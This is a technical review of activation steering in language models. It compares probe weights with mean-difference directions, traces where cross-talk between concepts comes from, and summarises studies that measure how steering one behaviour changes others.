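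Scaling representations to length one barely changed probe accuracy. For film-review sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 92.5 per cent with raw representations, 92.4 per cent with unit-length ones and 53.4 per cent with length alone. Across all 28 combinations, the raw and unit-length probes differed by at most 0.9 percentage points, and the length-only probes scored between 45 and 58 per cent, close to guessing. Some combinations are less informative, since even the raw probe reached only 57.6 per cent for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B. A linear probe on length alone can also only test whether longer means more of the concept, so it would miss a concept that made some representations unusually long and others unusually short. Still, for these concepts, nearly everything a linear probe can use is in the direction of h.

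This makes the usual additive step harder to interpret, because h + αv changes both the direction and the length of h. The same α turns a short representation further than a long one. At the layers Aparin and Gaintseva steered, the standard deviation of the length at the last prompt token was 6 to 9 per cent of the average in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53 per cent in Gemma. A fixed step in Gemma therefore turns the representations of some inputs much further than others.

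A rotation turns the representation h until it has a chosen cosine with the probe direction v, while keeping the length of h fixed. It still causes cross-talk, because increasing the component along v at a fixed length shrinks the component at right angles to v. Turning h from a cosine of 0 to 0.7 leaves √(1 − 0.7²), or 71 per cent, of that perpendicular component. An additive step along v leaves the perpendicular component at its original size, but the next normalisation shrinks it just as much if the final angle is the same.

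Layers that normalise their input therefore initially produce the same output for the two moves, but the longer representation remains in the residual stream and can affect later layers. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this by rotating representations to a fixed cosine and then making some of them 20 per cent longer. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. At a cosine of 0.7, perplexity was 152 times its normal value without the extra length and 84 times with it, so the model was badly damaged in both cases. At a cosine of 0.3, the figures were 1.71 and 1.69 times, so length hardly mattered at a strength that someone might use. The extra length also had little effect on how well steering worked, with differences of at most 2.5 percentage points at any one cosine.

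Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer representation can hold more information besides the steered concept. A simpler possibility is that later layers add vectors of roughly the usual size, which can more easily outweigh the rest of h after a rotation has shrunk it. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. The experiments also used mean-difference directions at one layer per model, so the results may not apply exactly to probe directions.

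### The size of the step

Unlike the same-layer formula, the later-layer formula holds only for small steps. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that the terms the formula leaves out grow with the square of the step, so doubling α doubles the predicted change but roughly quadruples the error. One can check whether a step is in the linear range by also taking the opposite step. If the response is linear, the two changes sum to zero, so a sum well away from zero shows that it is not.

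The extent of the linear range can depend on the starting point. Mammen and colleagues fitted polynomials to the responses of their driving model. Across all types of manoeuvre, even a fourth-degree polynomial explained only 34 to 77 per cent of the variation, but within one type, polynomials of degree one to three were enough. A single cross-effect matrix for all inputs would therefore describe such a model poorly.

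Many readouts saturate as the step grows. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyses this for mean-difference vectors in a simplified language model in which each concept is a set of words. The probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, levelling off at large steps. The probabilities of some other concepts fall steadily, while others can rise before falling towards zero. Cross-talk can therefore change sign as the step grows, so researchers who each test a single, different step size may report opposite effects. Experiments on eleven real models mostly confirmed the S-shaped curve for the target, although some models produced stray punctuation at some step sizes.

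Some of this cross-talk occurs because probabilities must sum to 1. If steering raises the target's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the total for everything else must fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Each alternative's probability could halve even if the step changed nothing specific to that alternative. Ratios between the alternatives' probabilities, or their scores before the model converts them into probabilities, show whether the step has favoured one alternative over another.

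*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* also examines the model's average prediction error, which rises with the square of α near zero. Halving a small step therefore cuts the added error to about a quarter, while the target response, which is roughly linear there, falls only to about half. In the theory, the error must rise because the unsteered model already predicts its training data perfectly. In the real models, the error on a million tokens of web text also rose for steps in both directions, then levelled off at very large steps. Normalisation bounds what the later layers add, while αv grows without limit, so the output eventually depends only on the direction of the step and not on the prompt. Every readout of the output then settles at a value set by that direction.

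Well before that point, a step can take the representation outside the region where real ones lie. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves in its main theorem that, for a random steering vector, the probability that a steered representation exactly matches one produced by a real prompt is zero. However, even a tiny step would almost certainly miss all the real representations, because prompts are discrete and the space of representations is continuous, so the distance from the real ones is what matters in practice. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that the rest of the network decodes a representation less reliably the further it lies from the real ones. This is plausible, but it is an assumption of the paper's model, not a finding.

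*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives more direct evidence by comparing straight steps with steps along a curve fitted to real representations. In tasks such as working out which day is four days after Monday, straight steps produced outputs far from the model's normal range of behaviour, while steps along the curve changed the answers smoothly and in order. If the days of the week form a ring, for instance, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the empty middle, so a probe direction that is right for a short move can be wrong for a long one.

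### Four sources of cross-talk

Cross-talk can come from overlapping readouts, correlation in the data used to find the direction, real dependence inside the model, or general disturbance. Several of these can contribute to the same change, but they require different remedies.

Readouts overlap when the network represents two concepts along directions that are not at right angles. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of coordination and power, related concepts whose steering vectors may point in similar directions. Some overlap is unavoidable if a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, since a space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to each other. Projecting one direction out of another removes the overlap at that layer, but J can reintroduce cross-talk in later layers.

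Correlation in the data, such as that between mass and distance in the galaxy survey, can tilt a probe direction even if the network represents the two concepts along orthogonal directions. The cosine between the two probe directions is again nonzero, so researchers cannot tell from the angle alone whether the overlap comes from the network or the sample. Refitting the probes on data without the correlation can help distinguish the two. If the angle moves towards 90 degrees, the sample probably caused at least part of the overlap.

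Real dependence means that the network uses one concept to compute another, as in the harm and refusal example. Its effect appears only after later layers have run, and it would remain even if the researcher had found a perfect direction. Changing the first concept can change the second without the reverse being true. The dependence may also reflect a real relationship, as when a step towards higher stellar mass raises the decoded luminosity.

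General disturbance means changes that have little to do with the direction's meaning, such as shrinkage from normalisation or errors that follow when a representation leaves its usual region. It need not be proportional to the target response. Billa measured how much steering altered a model's word probabilities on 50 unrelated prompts. For arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B, the target word's probability rose by 0.84 per unit of this unwanted change at the layer Billa's method recommended and by 0.094 at the middle layer.

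Random directions with the same step size are a natural control for general disturbance, but they may underestimate it. In a small set of runs, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the length of h and its cosine with the target direction fixed while rotating the rest of h by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Perplexity rose by 15 to 21 per cent when they rotated it towards random directions, and by 32 to 43 per cent towards directions in which real representations vary a lot. A fairer control would therefore use directions that match the probe direction in both step size and how much real representations vary along them.

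## Is the direction that best reads a concept the best one to move along?

The direction that best reads a concept is usually not the best one to move along. A probe's weights both pick up the concept and cancel other signals that would disturb the reading, so moving along the weights changes those signals too. The main alternative, the mean-difference direction, avoids this problem but picks up whatever else is correlated with the concept in the data.

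### Filters and patterns

The distinction comes from brain imaging, where researchers fit linear classifiers to recordings from many sensors and often treat a large weight as a sign that the sensor picks up the brain process of interest. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) show in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this can be badly wrong, and warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place. They call the weight vector a filter and contrast it with a pattern, which describes how strongly, and with which sign, each sensor's reading changes with the signal.

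In one of their examples, the first sensor records a brain signal s plus the heartbeat n, and the second records only the heartbeat:

h = s(1, 0) + n(1, 1)

The first sensor measures s + n and the second measures n, so the filter (1, −1) recovers the signal exactly: (s + n) − n = s. The signal appears only in the first sensor, so its pattern is (1, 0), but the filter gives the second sensor as much weight as the first.

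Now let h be a network's representation, s a concept, and n a distractor, meaning anything else that varies. Moving h by (1, −1) raises s by 2 and lowers n by 1, because (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1). The probe's reading also rises by 2, matching the change in s, but it doesn't reflect the change in n because the filter cancels n. Moving along (1, 0) would have raised s alone.

Haufe and colleagues prove that every filter has exactly one corresponding pattern, which for a single concept is proportional to

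Σ_h w

where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of h, a table of the covariances between all pairs of its entries. Each entry of Σ_h w is the covariance between one entry of h and the probe's prediction. If s and n are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, then Σ_h = [2, 1; 1, 1], and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), as it should. Filter and pattern point the same way if the entries of h are uncorrelated and vary equally, but this is rarely true of real data.

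According to *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), the distractors largely determine which way a filter points. Unstructured noise pulls the filter towards the pattern, because no choice of weights can cancel such noise, but smaller weights reduce its effect. If we add independent noise with variance 1 to both entries of h in the example, the best filter becomes proportional to (2, −1), which equals 3(1, 0) − (1, 1). Moving along this filter lowers the distractor by a third as much as it raises the concept, instead of half as much. A ridge penalty works like added noise, so a heavier penalty also turns a probe direction towards the pattern.

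*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the pattern produced by this conversion depends on the filter only through its predictions. Two probes that make the same predictions therefore have the same pattern, even if they use different parts of h. A probe with zero weight on half the dimensions can still have a pattern with large entries in those dimensions. The pattern is useful for choosing a move because it describes how the data vary with the prediction, but it does not show which dimensions the probe, or the network, relies on.

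### Patterns carry correlated concepts along

The pattern was clean in the example because the concept and the distractor were uncorrelated. Suppose instead that a representation contains two concepts, A and B:

h = z_A a + z_B b + noise

Here z_A and z_B are the amounts of the two concepts, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a and b are the directions in which they change h. Their correlation is ρ, and the noise is unrelated to both. The pattern for A is the covariance of h with z_A. The first term contributes a, since the variance of z_A is 1, and the second contributes ρb, so the pattern is

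a + ρb

Moving along the pattern for concept A raises concept B by ρ standard deviations for each standard deviation of A, where ρ is the correlation between them. If mass and redshift had a correlation of 0.6 in a galaxy catalogue, moving along the pattern for mass would raise redshift by 0.6 standard deviations for each standard deviation of mass. Collecting more galaxies in the same way would not help, because the correlation would stay the same. Haufe and colleagues' conversion has this property by design, because it requires the part of the representation h not attributed to the concept to be uncorrelated with it. Anything correlated with the concept therefore counts as part of the pattern.

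A filter can avoid this error. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) and there is no noise, the best filter for A is (1, 0), however strongly A and B are correlated. Noise gives the filter a component along b, because B then helps to predict A. With ρ = 0.6 and a noise variance of 1 in each entry, the filter is proportional to (1.64, 0.6), so moving along it raises B by 0.37 for each unit of A, compared with 0.6 for the pattern.

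The table shows how much B changes for each unit increase in A in three noise-free cases.

| Direction a | Direction b | Correlation ρ | Move along the filter | Move along the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.6 | −0.5 | +0.6 |

Moving along a filter thus causes cross-talk when the network's directions for two concepts overlap, and moving along a pattern causes it when the concepts are correlated in the data. In the last row both conditions hold, and the two moves change B in opposite directions. Regressing h on A and B together, or balancing the data so that ρ is zero, can remove the ρb term, but both methods require labels for B.

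### The shortest step and the most typical step

Filters and patterns are solutions to different problems. Suppose we want to raise the probe's reading by c. Any step δ with wᵀδ = c will do this. The shortest is

δ = c w / ||w||²

because any part of the step at right angles to w adds length without changing the reading. A move along the probe direction is therefore the shortest one that produces a given change in the probe. For the same reason, as *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) notes, the weight vector is the direction in which a classifier's output rises fastest.

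Alternatively, we can look for the step that is least unlikely given how real representations vary. If they follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ_h, a difference δ between two of them is less likely the larger δᵀΣ_h⁻¹δ is. This quantity counts a step as large if it goes in a direction in which the data hardly vary. Minimising it, again with wᵀδ = c, requires Σ_h⁻¹δ to be a multiple of w, which gives

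δ = c Σ_h w / (wᵀΣ_h w)

This is a step along the pattern. Under the same assumption, it equals the average difference between inputs whose probe readings differ by c.

A second example from Haufe and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. Two classes have averages at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), so their averages differ only in the first dimension. Because the two dimensions are negatively correlated within each class, the best linear classifier gives the second dimension twice the weight of the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class labels, compared with 0.83 for the first dimension alone and 0.04 for the second.

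Suppose we move the average negative example along these weights until its reading equals that of the average positive example. It ends up at (−0.9, 1.2). It has covered only a fifth of the distance between the classes in the first dimension, and has moved about three standard deviations away from both in the second, where the classes do not differ. The classifier scores it as a typical positive example, although it resembles neither class. Moving along the pattern instead takes it to (1.5, 0), the average of the positive class, but requires a step of length 3 rather than 1.34.

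Neither a short step nor a typical one is guaranteed to change only the concept. A step's length is a poor guide to its effects if the network is more sensitive in some directions than in others. A typical step keeps the result closer to real data, but it also changes other features that are correlated with the concept in those data.

### Pattern-based concept activation vectors

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied this distinction to concept activation vectors. An ordinary CAV is a filter because it comes from a linear classifier. To get a pattern-CAV, they reverse the regression and predict each entry of h from the concept label. For a yes-or-no concept, the result is the mean-difference direction, so the many steering methods that use it already move along a pattern.

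They first compared ordinary CAVs with pattern-CAVs on artificial points in a plane, where the concept moves points along the horizontal axis. When they stretched that axis by a factor of 1,000, logistic regression gave it a correspondingly smaller weight, so the ordinary CAV turned away from it. When they added a distractor at an angle, the ordinary CAV turned in a direction that reduced the distractor's spread. The pattern-CAV stayed aligned with the horizontal axis in both tests.

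They then built a classifier that ignored the concept, so the slope of its score along the true concept direction was zero. The slope along the pattern-CAV was also zero whatever the angle of the distractor, but the slope along the ordinary CAV depended on that angle, so a TCAV test could indicate an influence that did not exist. These examples favour patterns, though, because the distractors were uncorrelated with the concept.

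For real networks, the true direction was found by taking pairs of images that differed only in the concept and subtracting one representation from the other. The pairs included skin lesions with and without a timestamp in the picture, hand X-rays with altered brightness, and artificial birds with interchangeable parts. At all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, the pattern-CAVs were closer to the true direction, while the ordinary CAVs were better at separating images with and without the concept. The better alignment is not surprising, because if a concept occurs at random, the difference between the average representations with and without it is an estimate of the average difference within pairs.

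Correcting a faulty classifier is a more demanding test. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on skin images in which only melanomas had timestamps, then retrained them with a penalty on the output's slope along the timestamp CAV. They used a separate method to estimate how much each part of the image contributed to the decision. In VGG16, the timestamp's share was 0.62 without the correction, 0.54 to 0.60 with ordinary CAVs and 0.26 with the pattern-CAV.

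For another network, ResNet18, the pattern-CAV raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 0.54 to 0.73, while ordinary CAVs achieved at most 0.60. But it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76, and no ordinary CAV lowered it below 0.82. The penalised direction therefore probably contained information useful for diagnosis. This may be an example of the a + ρb problem, because timestamps and melanoma were correlated in the training data.

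Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work. They also consider filters better for deciding whether a concept is present.

### Between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between a filter and its pattern, which they define as

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ_W is the covariance of the representations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. λ is expressed in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. If λ is very large, Σ_W hardly matters and the direction is almost the same as that of Δμ. As λ shrinks, the direction turns away from dimensions in which examples of the same class vary widely. As λ approaches zero, with enough data, it becomes the Fisher discriminant, which is the best possible filter if both classes are normally distributed with the same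 covariance. Converting this filter to a pattern with Σ_h w gives a multiple of Δμ, so the two ends of the range are a filter and its own pattern.

They used 14 such directions for truthfulness and 14 for sentiment in each of three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They measured how well a direction reads a concept by the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than one without it. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For steering towards truthfulness, they measured how much the move favoured the true answer to a question over the most probable false one. For sentiment, they measured how much it favoured positive over negative words after the start of a review.

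A direction could also do well in such a comparison simply because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker measured how much steering changed the model's next-word probabilities on 200 neutral sentences. For each direction, they reported the steering effect at the strength that changed these probabilities by the same small amount.

The best directions for reading and for steering differed in all six combinations of model and concept. Reading scores peaked at 0.96 to 0.98 when λ was between τ and 3τ, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest when λ was between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect.

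The assumption that only the part of a step along Δμ changes the model's behaviour explains most of this. The directions at the probe end had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ. With the side effect held fixed, steps along them could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, which is not enough to compensate. A calculation based on this assumption correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases. It underestimated the effect of intermediate directions on sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so the rest of the step must have helped there too.

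Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model, using six directions instead of 14. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best reading directions were, although the two ranges overlapped in four of them. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where steering along the mean difference had almost no effect.

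The exact position of the best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction was initially 27 to 56 per cent more effective than the mean difference. But Sadeghi and Becker had computed the directions from the first 120 words of each review and applied them to only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When they used the same text for both steps, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31 per cent in Qwen. For truthfulness, no direction beat the mean difference by the 10 per cent they had required in advance, but intermediate directions did at some other layers.

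They also tried a third concept, whether the model can answer a question correctly, and steered towards "unknown" to make it say that it did not know. The probe direction did better here than on the first two concepts. Among wrong answers that the model did not give consistently, steering along the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, while the probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by at most 9 points.

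Sadeghi and Becker list several limits:

- The study covers three concepts and three models, with one layer per model in the main analyses.
- They tested truthfulness on a single dataset and used it both to find the directions and to evaluate them.
- They calculated the directions from a formula instead of training probes. A logistic probe with a very small penalty can point in a different direction.
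- They had fewer examples than dimensions, so the smallest values of λ do not give the true Fisher discriminant.
- They measured the side effect on neutral text, and two directions with the same side effect there may disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

The experiments held general disturbance fixed and showed that directions near the mean difference usually steer more strongly. They did not measure whether these directions also cause less cross-talk with other named concepts, and the a + ρb result gives a reason to doubt that they always do.

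Other comparisons differ on how well the mean difference reads a concept. Across six models and six datasets, Gao and colleagues found it about 7 percentage points less accurate than their tuned ridge probe on average over layers, and 4 points less at the best layer. But it was more stable on average when they refitted it on reduced data. They still use probe weights for steering, but say that high accuracy alone does not ensure a reliable direction.

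By contrast, the mean difference was among the best detection methods in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark tests detection and steering separately, with 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For steering, a language model gives each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is their harmonic mean, so an output rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

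The results may differ partly because the benchmark uses only 144 training examples per concept, which makes it hard to estimate which distractors to cancel. The benchmark also scores a text by its highest-scoring token. When Sadeghi and Becker applied this kind of scoring to directions they had fitted at the last token, detection scores fell by 0.04 to 0.10.

In the benchmark, asking the model for the concept in the prompt worked better than any steering method. Some methods use separate vectors for detecting a concept and steering toward it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break representations into many features, has one set of weights for detecting a feature and another for writing it back into the representation. The benchmark uses the first set for detection and the second for steering. But a method that trains one vector for both tasks was competitive on both, so the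 best vectors for the two tasks may sometimes be close.

### Probes as measuring functions

The direction of a step along a probe's weights also depends on the units of h. Gao and colleagues, for example, train their probes on representations rescaled so that every dimension has a standard deviation of 1. To apply a probe to the original representation, they divide each weight by that dimension's original standard deviation. This is correct for a probe, but a step has to be multiplied by the standard deviations instead. If two dimensions have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the vector (1, 1) in the rescaled space becomes (0.1, 1) as a probe and (10, 1) as a step, which are 79 degrees apart.

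A probe takes a representation and returns a number, while a step changes one representation into another. Both are written as lists of numbers of the same length, so it is easy to use one as the other.

Sadeghi and Becker had to treat probes and steering vectors differently when they transferred them between models. They used neutral text to fit linear maps between the representations of each pair of models. To transfer a steering vector from model A to model B, they applied the map from A to B. To transfer a probe, they used the map from B to A, which in effect translates B's representation into A's and applies the probe there. For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. The transferred steering vectors, which were mean differences, kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect, a smaller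 share than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

Turning a measuring function into a displacement requires a rule for how costly each step is. If the cost of a step is δᵀMδ for some matrix M, the cheapest step for a given change in reading is proportional to M⁻¹w. The directions discussed so far correspond to different choices of M:

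| What the step keeps small | M | Direction of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Its length | I | w |
| Its unlikelihood in the data | Σ_h⁻¹ | Σ_h w |
| The change in the model's word probabilities | C | C⁻¹w |

The last row applies to small steps at the final layer of a language model, where each word has a vector and the word's score is the dot product of that vector with h. C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, weighted by the words' current probabilities.

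The causal inner product, which Park, Choe and Veitch proposed in 2024, uses an M that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. With such an M, the step M⁻¹w_A leaves the reading for B unchanged, because w_BᵀM⁻¹w_A is zero. In the example with s and n, M⁻¹ = [2, 1; 1, 1] has this property and turns the filter (1, −1) into the clean step (1, 0). In a language-model example from *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, a step from male to female might change the difference between the scores for "king" and "queen" but not between those for "king" and "King".

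Choosing M in this way requires deciding which concepts can vary independently, as does defining a clean direction. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* adds that fixed differences between scores do not guarantee fixed probabilities, because each word's probability depends on the scores of all the other words.

The same paper proposes dual steering, which uses the last row of the table. It looks for the representation that gives the probe a chosen reading while changing the model's word probabilities as little as possible. It takes many small steps along C⁻¹w, recalculating C after each one. This amounts to adding w to the probability-weighted average word vector instead of to h.

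The paper proves that dual steering disturbs other concepts as little as possible, under two assumptions. The first is that the vocabulary consists of neutral words and pairs of words that differ only in the target concept, such as "father" and "mother", and that the concept splits the probability of every pair in the same ratio. The second is that the probe gives the correct probability of the concept for every possible representation. The paper calls the second assumption stringent, and a probe that has learned a correlated concept would violate it.

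In experiments with Gemma-3-4B and the image-text model MetaCLIP-2, dual steering preserved the probabilities of unrelated outputs better than adding the probe vector. When steering verbs towards the third person, adding the probe vector shifted probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly from words such as "maintain" to "maintains". In another test, adding the probe vector to steer the caption of a cat photo towards "dog" temporarily made a picture of both a cat and a dog the best match.

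Dual steering works poorly when the model is very confident. If almost all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", C contains almost no information about the direction from "father" to "mother", and C⁻¹w is undefined or unstable. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to C solves this. In directions where C is close to zero, the step then follows w, as in plain addition, until other words become probable enough. The method also applies only to the final layer, whereas most steering is done in earlier layers.

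Plain addition can still preserve other concepts. At the final layer, it does so when the total probability of the paired words stays roughly constant during the move. This happens, for example, when nearly all the probability is already on words such as "father" and "mother", and the vector raises their scores more than those of neutral words such as "friend". Probability then moves within the pairs rather than to the neutral words. In the experiments, adding the mean difference between representations often kept the total roughly constant, but even then the ranking of the unrelated words sometimes changed considerably.

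## How much do other quantities change in practice, and can it be predicted?

In one study of 67 behaviours, steering a language model towards one of them significantly changed between a third and a half of the others. Researchers can often predict whether a behaviour will increase or decrease without steering the model, but the best guide to the size of the change is how much that behaviour changed in earlier steering experiments.

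### Four concepts with known labels

Mueller and colleagues used their artificial grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. The grammar's four concepts are voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

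They steered features of sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into many features, rather than moving representations along probe directions. For each of the eleven concept values, such as "past" or "science", they found the feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it and set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. The autoencoder turned the altered features back into a representation, and the model continued from there. They used probes only to measure the effects, with a logistic regression at the final layer giving a score for each concept value. Δ_ij is the change in the score for value j after steering the feature for value i.

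Two ratios summarise the resulting cross-effect matrix:

selectivity of feature i = |Δ_ii| / Σ_j |Δ_ij|

independence of concept value i = |Δ_ii| / Σ_j |Δ_ji|

Both sums run over the values of the other concepts. The sums for "past" leave out "present", because raising one should lower the other. Selectivity compares the target response with the other changes the same feature caused. Independence compares the target response with the changes that other features caused in the same concept value.

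Each score divides the target response by the sum of all the other changes, so unlike a share, it can exceed 1. At a score of 1, the target response equals that sum. The sum has seven to nine terms, so the average unintended change is then only about an eighth of the target response. At a score of 0.25, it is about half.

The table gives average scores for three kinds of autoencoder. The ReLU type is the simplest, the Top-K type keeps only a fixed number of features active, and the shift type learns from differences between the representations of two sentences. The second column gives the correlation between "science" and "positive" in the autoencoder's training data.

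| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

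All the averages are below 1, although the best single feature reached a selectivity of 1.29 and the best concept value reached an independence of 1.67. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 raised half of the twelve scores and lowered the other half, so correlation in the autoencoder's training data is unlikely to be the main source of this cross-talk. However, only two of the eleven values in each average were correlated, so the averages could miss an effect limited to those two.

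Tests on unsteered sentences did not reveal the side effects of steering. In those tests, most features helped to predict only one concept, but changing a feature often affected several. This may be because a test on unsteered text examines only the weights that detect a feature, not those that write it back. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the final probes made the changes larger but slightly less selective.

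Some of the cross-talk may be general disturbance, since five times the highest natural value is a large change and the scores don't account for its size. The shift autoencoders are also at the final layer, where the probes are, so their scores follow from the angles between directions. The scores of the other two types also reflect what the network computes between the autoencoder and the probes.

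### Why additive moves can still cause cross-talk

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once to find out whether they interact. If they do not, the combined change in any readout is the sum of the separate changes:

Δ(both) = Δ(first) + Δ(second)

This prediction explained 98 to 100 per cent of the variance in the scores for "science" and "positive", at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the highest natural value.

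Steering effects add in any linear system, however large the cross-talk. Evidence that two components do not interact is therefore not evidence that either controls only one concept. Suppose one feature raises the science score by 2 and the positive score by 1, while another raises the positive score by 2 and the science score by 1. If their effects add, steering both raises each score by 3, even though each feature's unintended effect is half as large as its intended one.

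Additivity is still useful, because someone who has measured each move separately can predict the result of combining them. But the near-perfect explained variance may slightly overstate how accurate these predictions are. Pooling very weak and very strong moves spreads the changes over a wide range, and errors that are small compared with that range hardly lower the explained variance.

### A cross-effect matrix for 67 behaviours

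Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured cross-effects on a much larger scale, using 67 behaviours that include asking clarifying questions, using analogies, showing empathy and refusing risky requests. They steered three language models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) with mean-difference directions. They computed each direction from about 50 pairs of prompts that encourage or suppress a behaviour, and added it to every token at one middle layer.

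They expressed step size as a fraction of the representation's average length. For each behaviour, they looked for the widest range of positive and negative steps that kept the text intact, meaning that perplexity rose by no more than 20 per cent and the text did not become too repetitive. The largest usable step was 0.8 to 6 per cent in Gemma-3-4B, 2 to 10 per cent in Gemma-3-12B, and 30 to 80 per cent in Qwen. The same relative step could therefore leave the text intact in one model but degrade it in another.

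Within each range they tried five evenly spaced steps on 96 prompts, with four generated texts per step and prompt. The prompts covered ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline harmful requests, so that most behaviours had an occasion to appear. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every text on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt they fitted a straight line through the 20 scores s, whose slope is

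Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average step. Averaging the slopes over prompts gives b_ij, the rate at which behaviour j changes when one steers behaviour i. Multiplying by the width w_i of the range gives the entry of the cross-effect matrix:

Δ_ij = w_i b_ij

If a score rises from 2.0 to 2.5 as the step goes from −0.02 to +0.02, the slope is 12.5, the width is 0.04 and the entry is 0.5. An entry is therefore the change in score between the strongest negative step and the strongest positive one, about twice the change from the unsteered model to either extreme.

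Of the 67 directions, 52 reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change in two of the models, and 47 did in the third. Only these count as steered behaviours. Ong and colleagues then tested whether each cross-effect, the effect of steering one behaviour on another, differed from zero across prompts, correcting for the thousands of tests. In Gemma-3-4B, 33 per cent of the cross-effects were significant, and in the other two models about half were. Steering a typical behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others.

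The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model volunteer more suggestions, a behaviour the study calls initiative. The number of other behaviours affected varied widely between directions. In the same model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected only 9.

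Moving along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated step. This suggests that most of the cross-talk depends on the meaning of the directions rather than on general disturbance. However, the control covered only six combinations and one random seed, and random directions may underestimate the disturbance.

The judge model's scores agreed closely with those of a second judge from another model family (rank correlation 0.93), but less consistently with a human's ratings. One of the researchers rated 20 texts for each of 15 behaviours. The rank correlation with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and reached the preset target of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

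### One pattern behind most of the variation

In all three models, a single pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in the cross-effect matrix. A pattern is a fixed profile of changes across the measured behaviours, and steering different behaviours produces it to different degrees. This one contrasts elaboration, in the form of more examples, background and unrequested suggestions, with short, punchy answers. Many entries in the matrix therefore record the same change under different names. Ong and colleagues estimate that the matrix contains about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling its entries.

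The pattern does not seem to come mainly from the judge, which might give longer texts higher scores on many behaviours at once. On unsteered texts, the strongest pattern in the judge's scores explained only 9 to 10 per cent of their variance. A model based on response length explained 11 to 19 per cent of the variance in the cross-effects, and the main pattern remained after the scores were corrected for length.

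Some of these effects follow from the intended change. A direction for giving minimal answers should reduce the number of examples, so one that does this can still be clean by the earlier definition. To test how much such conflicts contribute to cross-talk, Ong and colleagues identified pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in unsteered text. These pairs made up 12 to 17 per cent of the significant effects, about the same as their share of all pairs, so they do not explain why cross-talk is so common.

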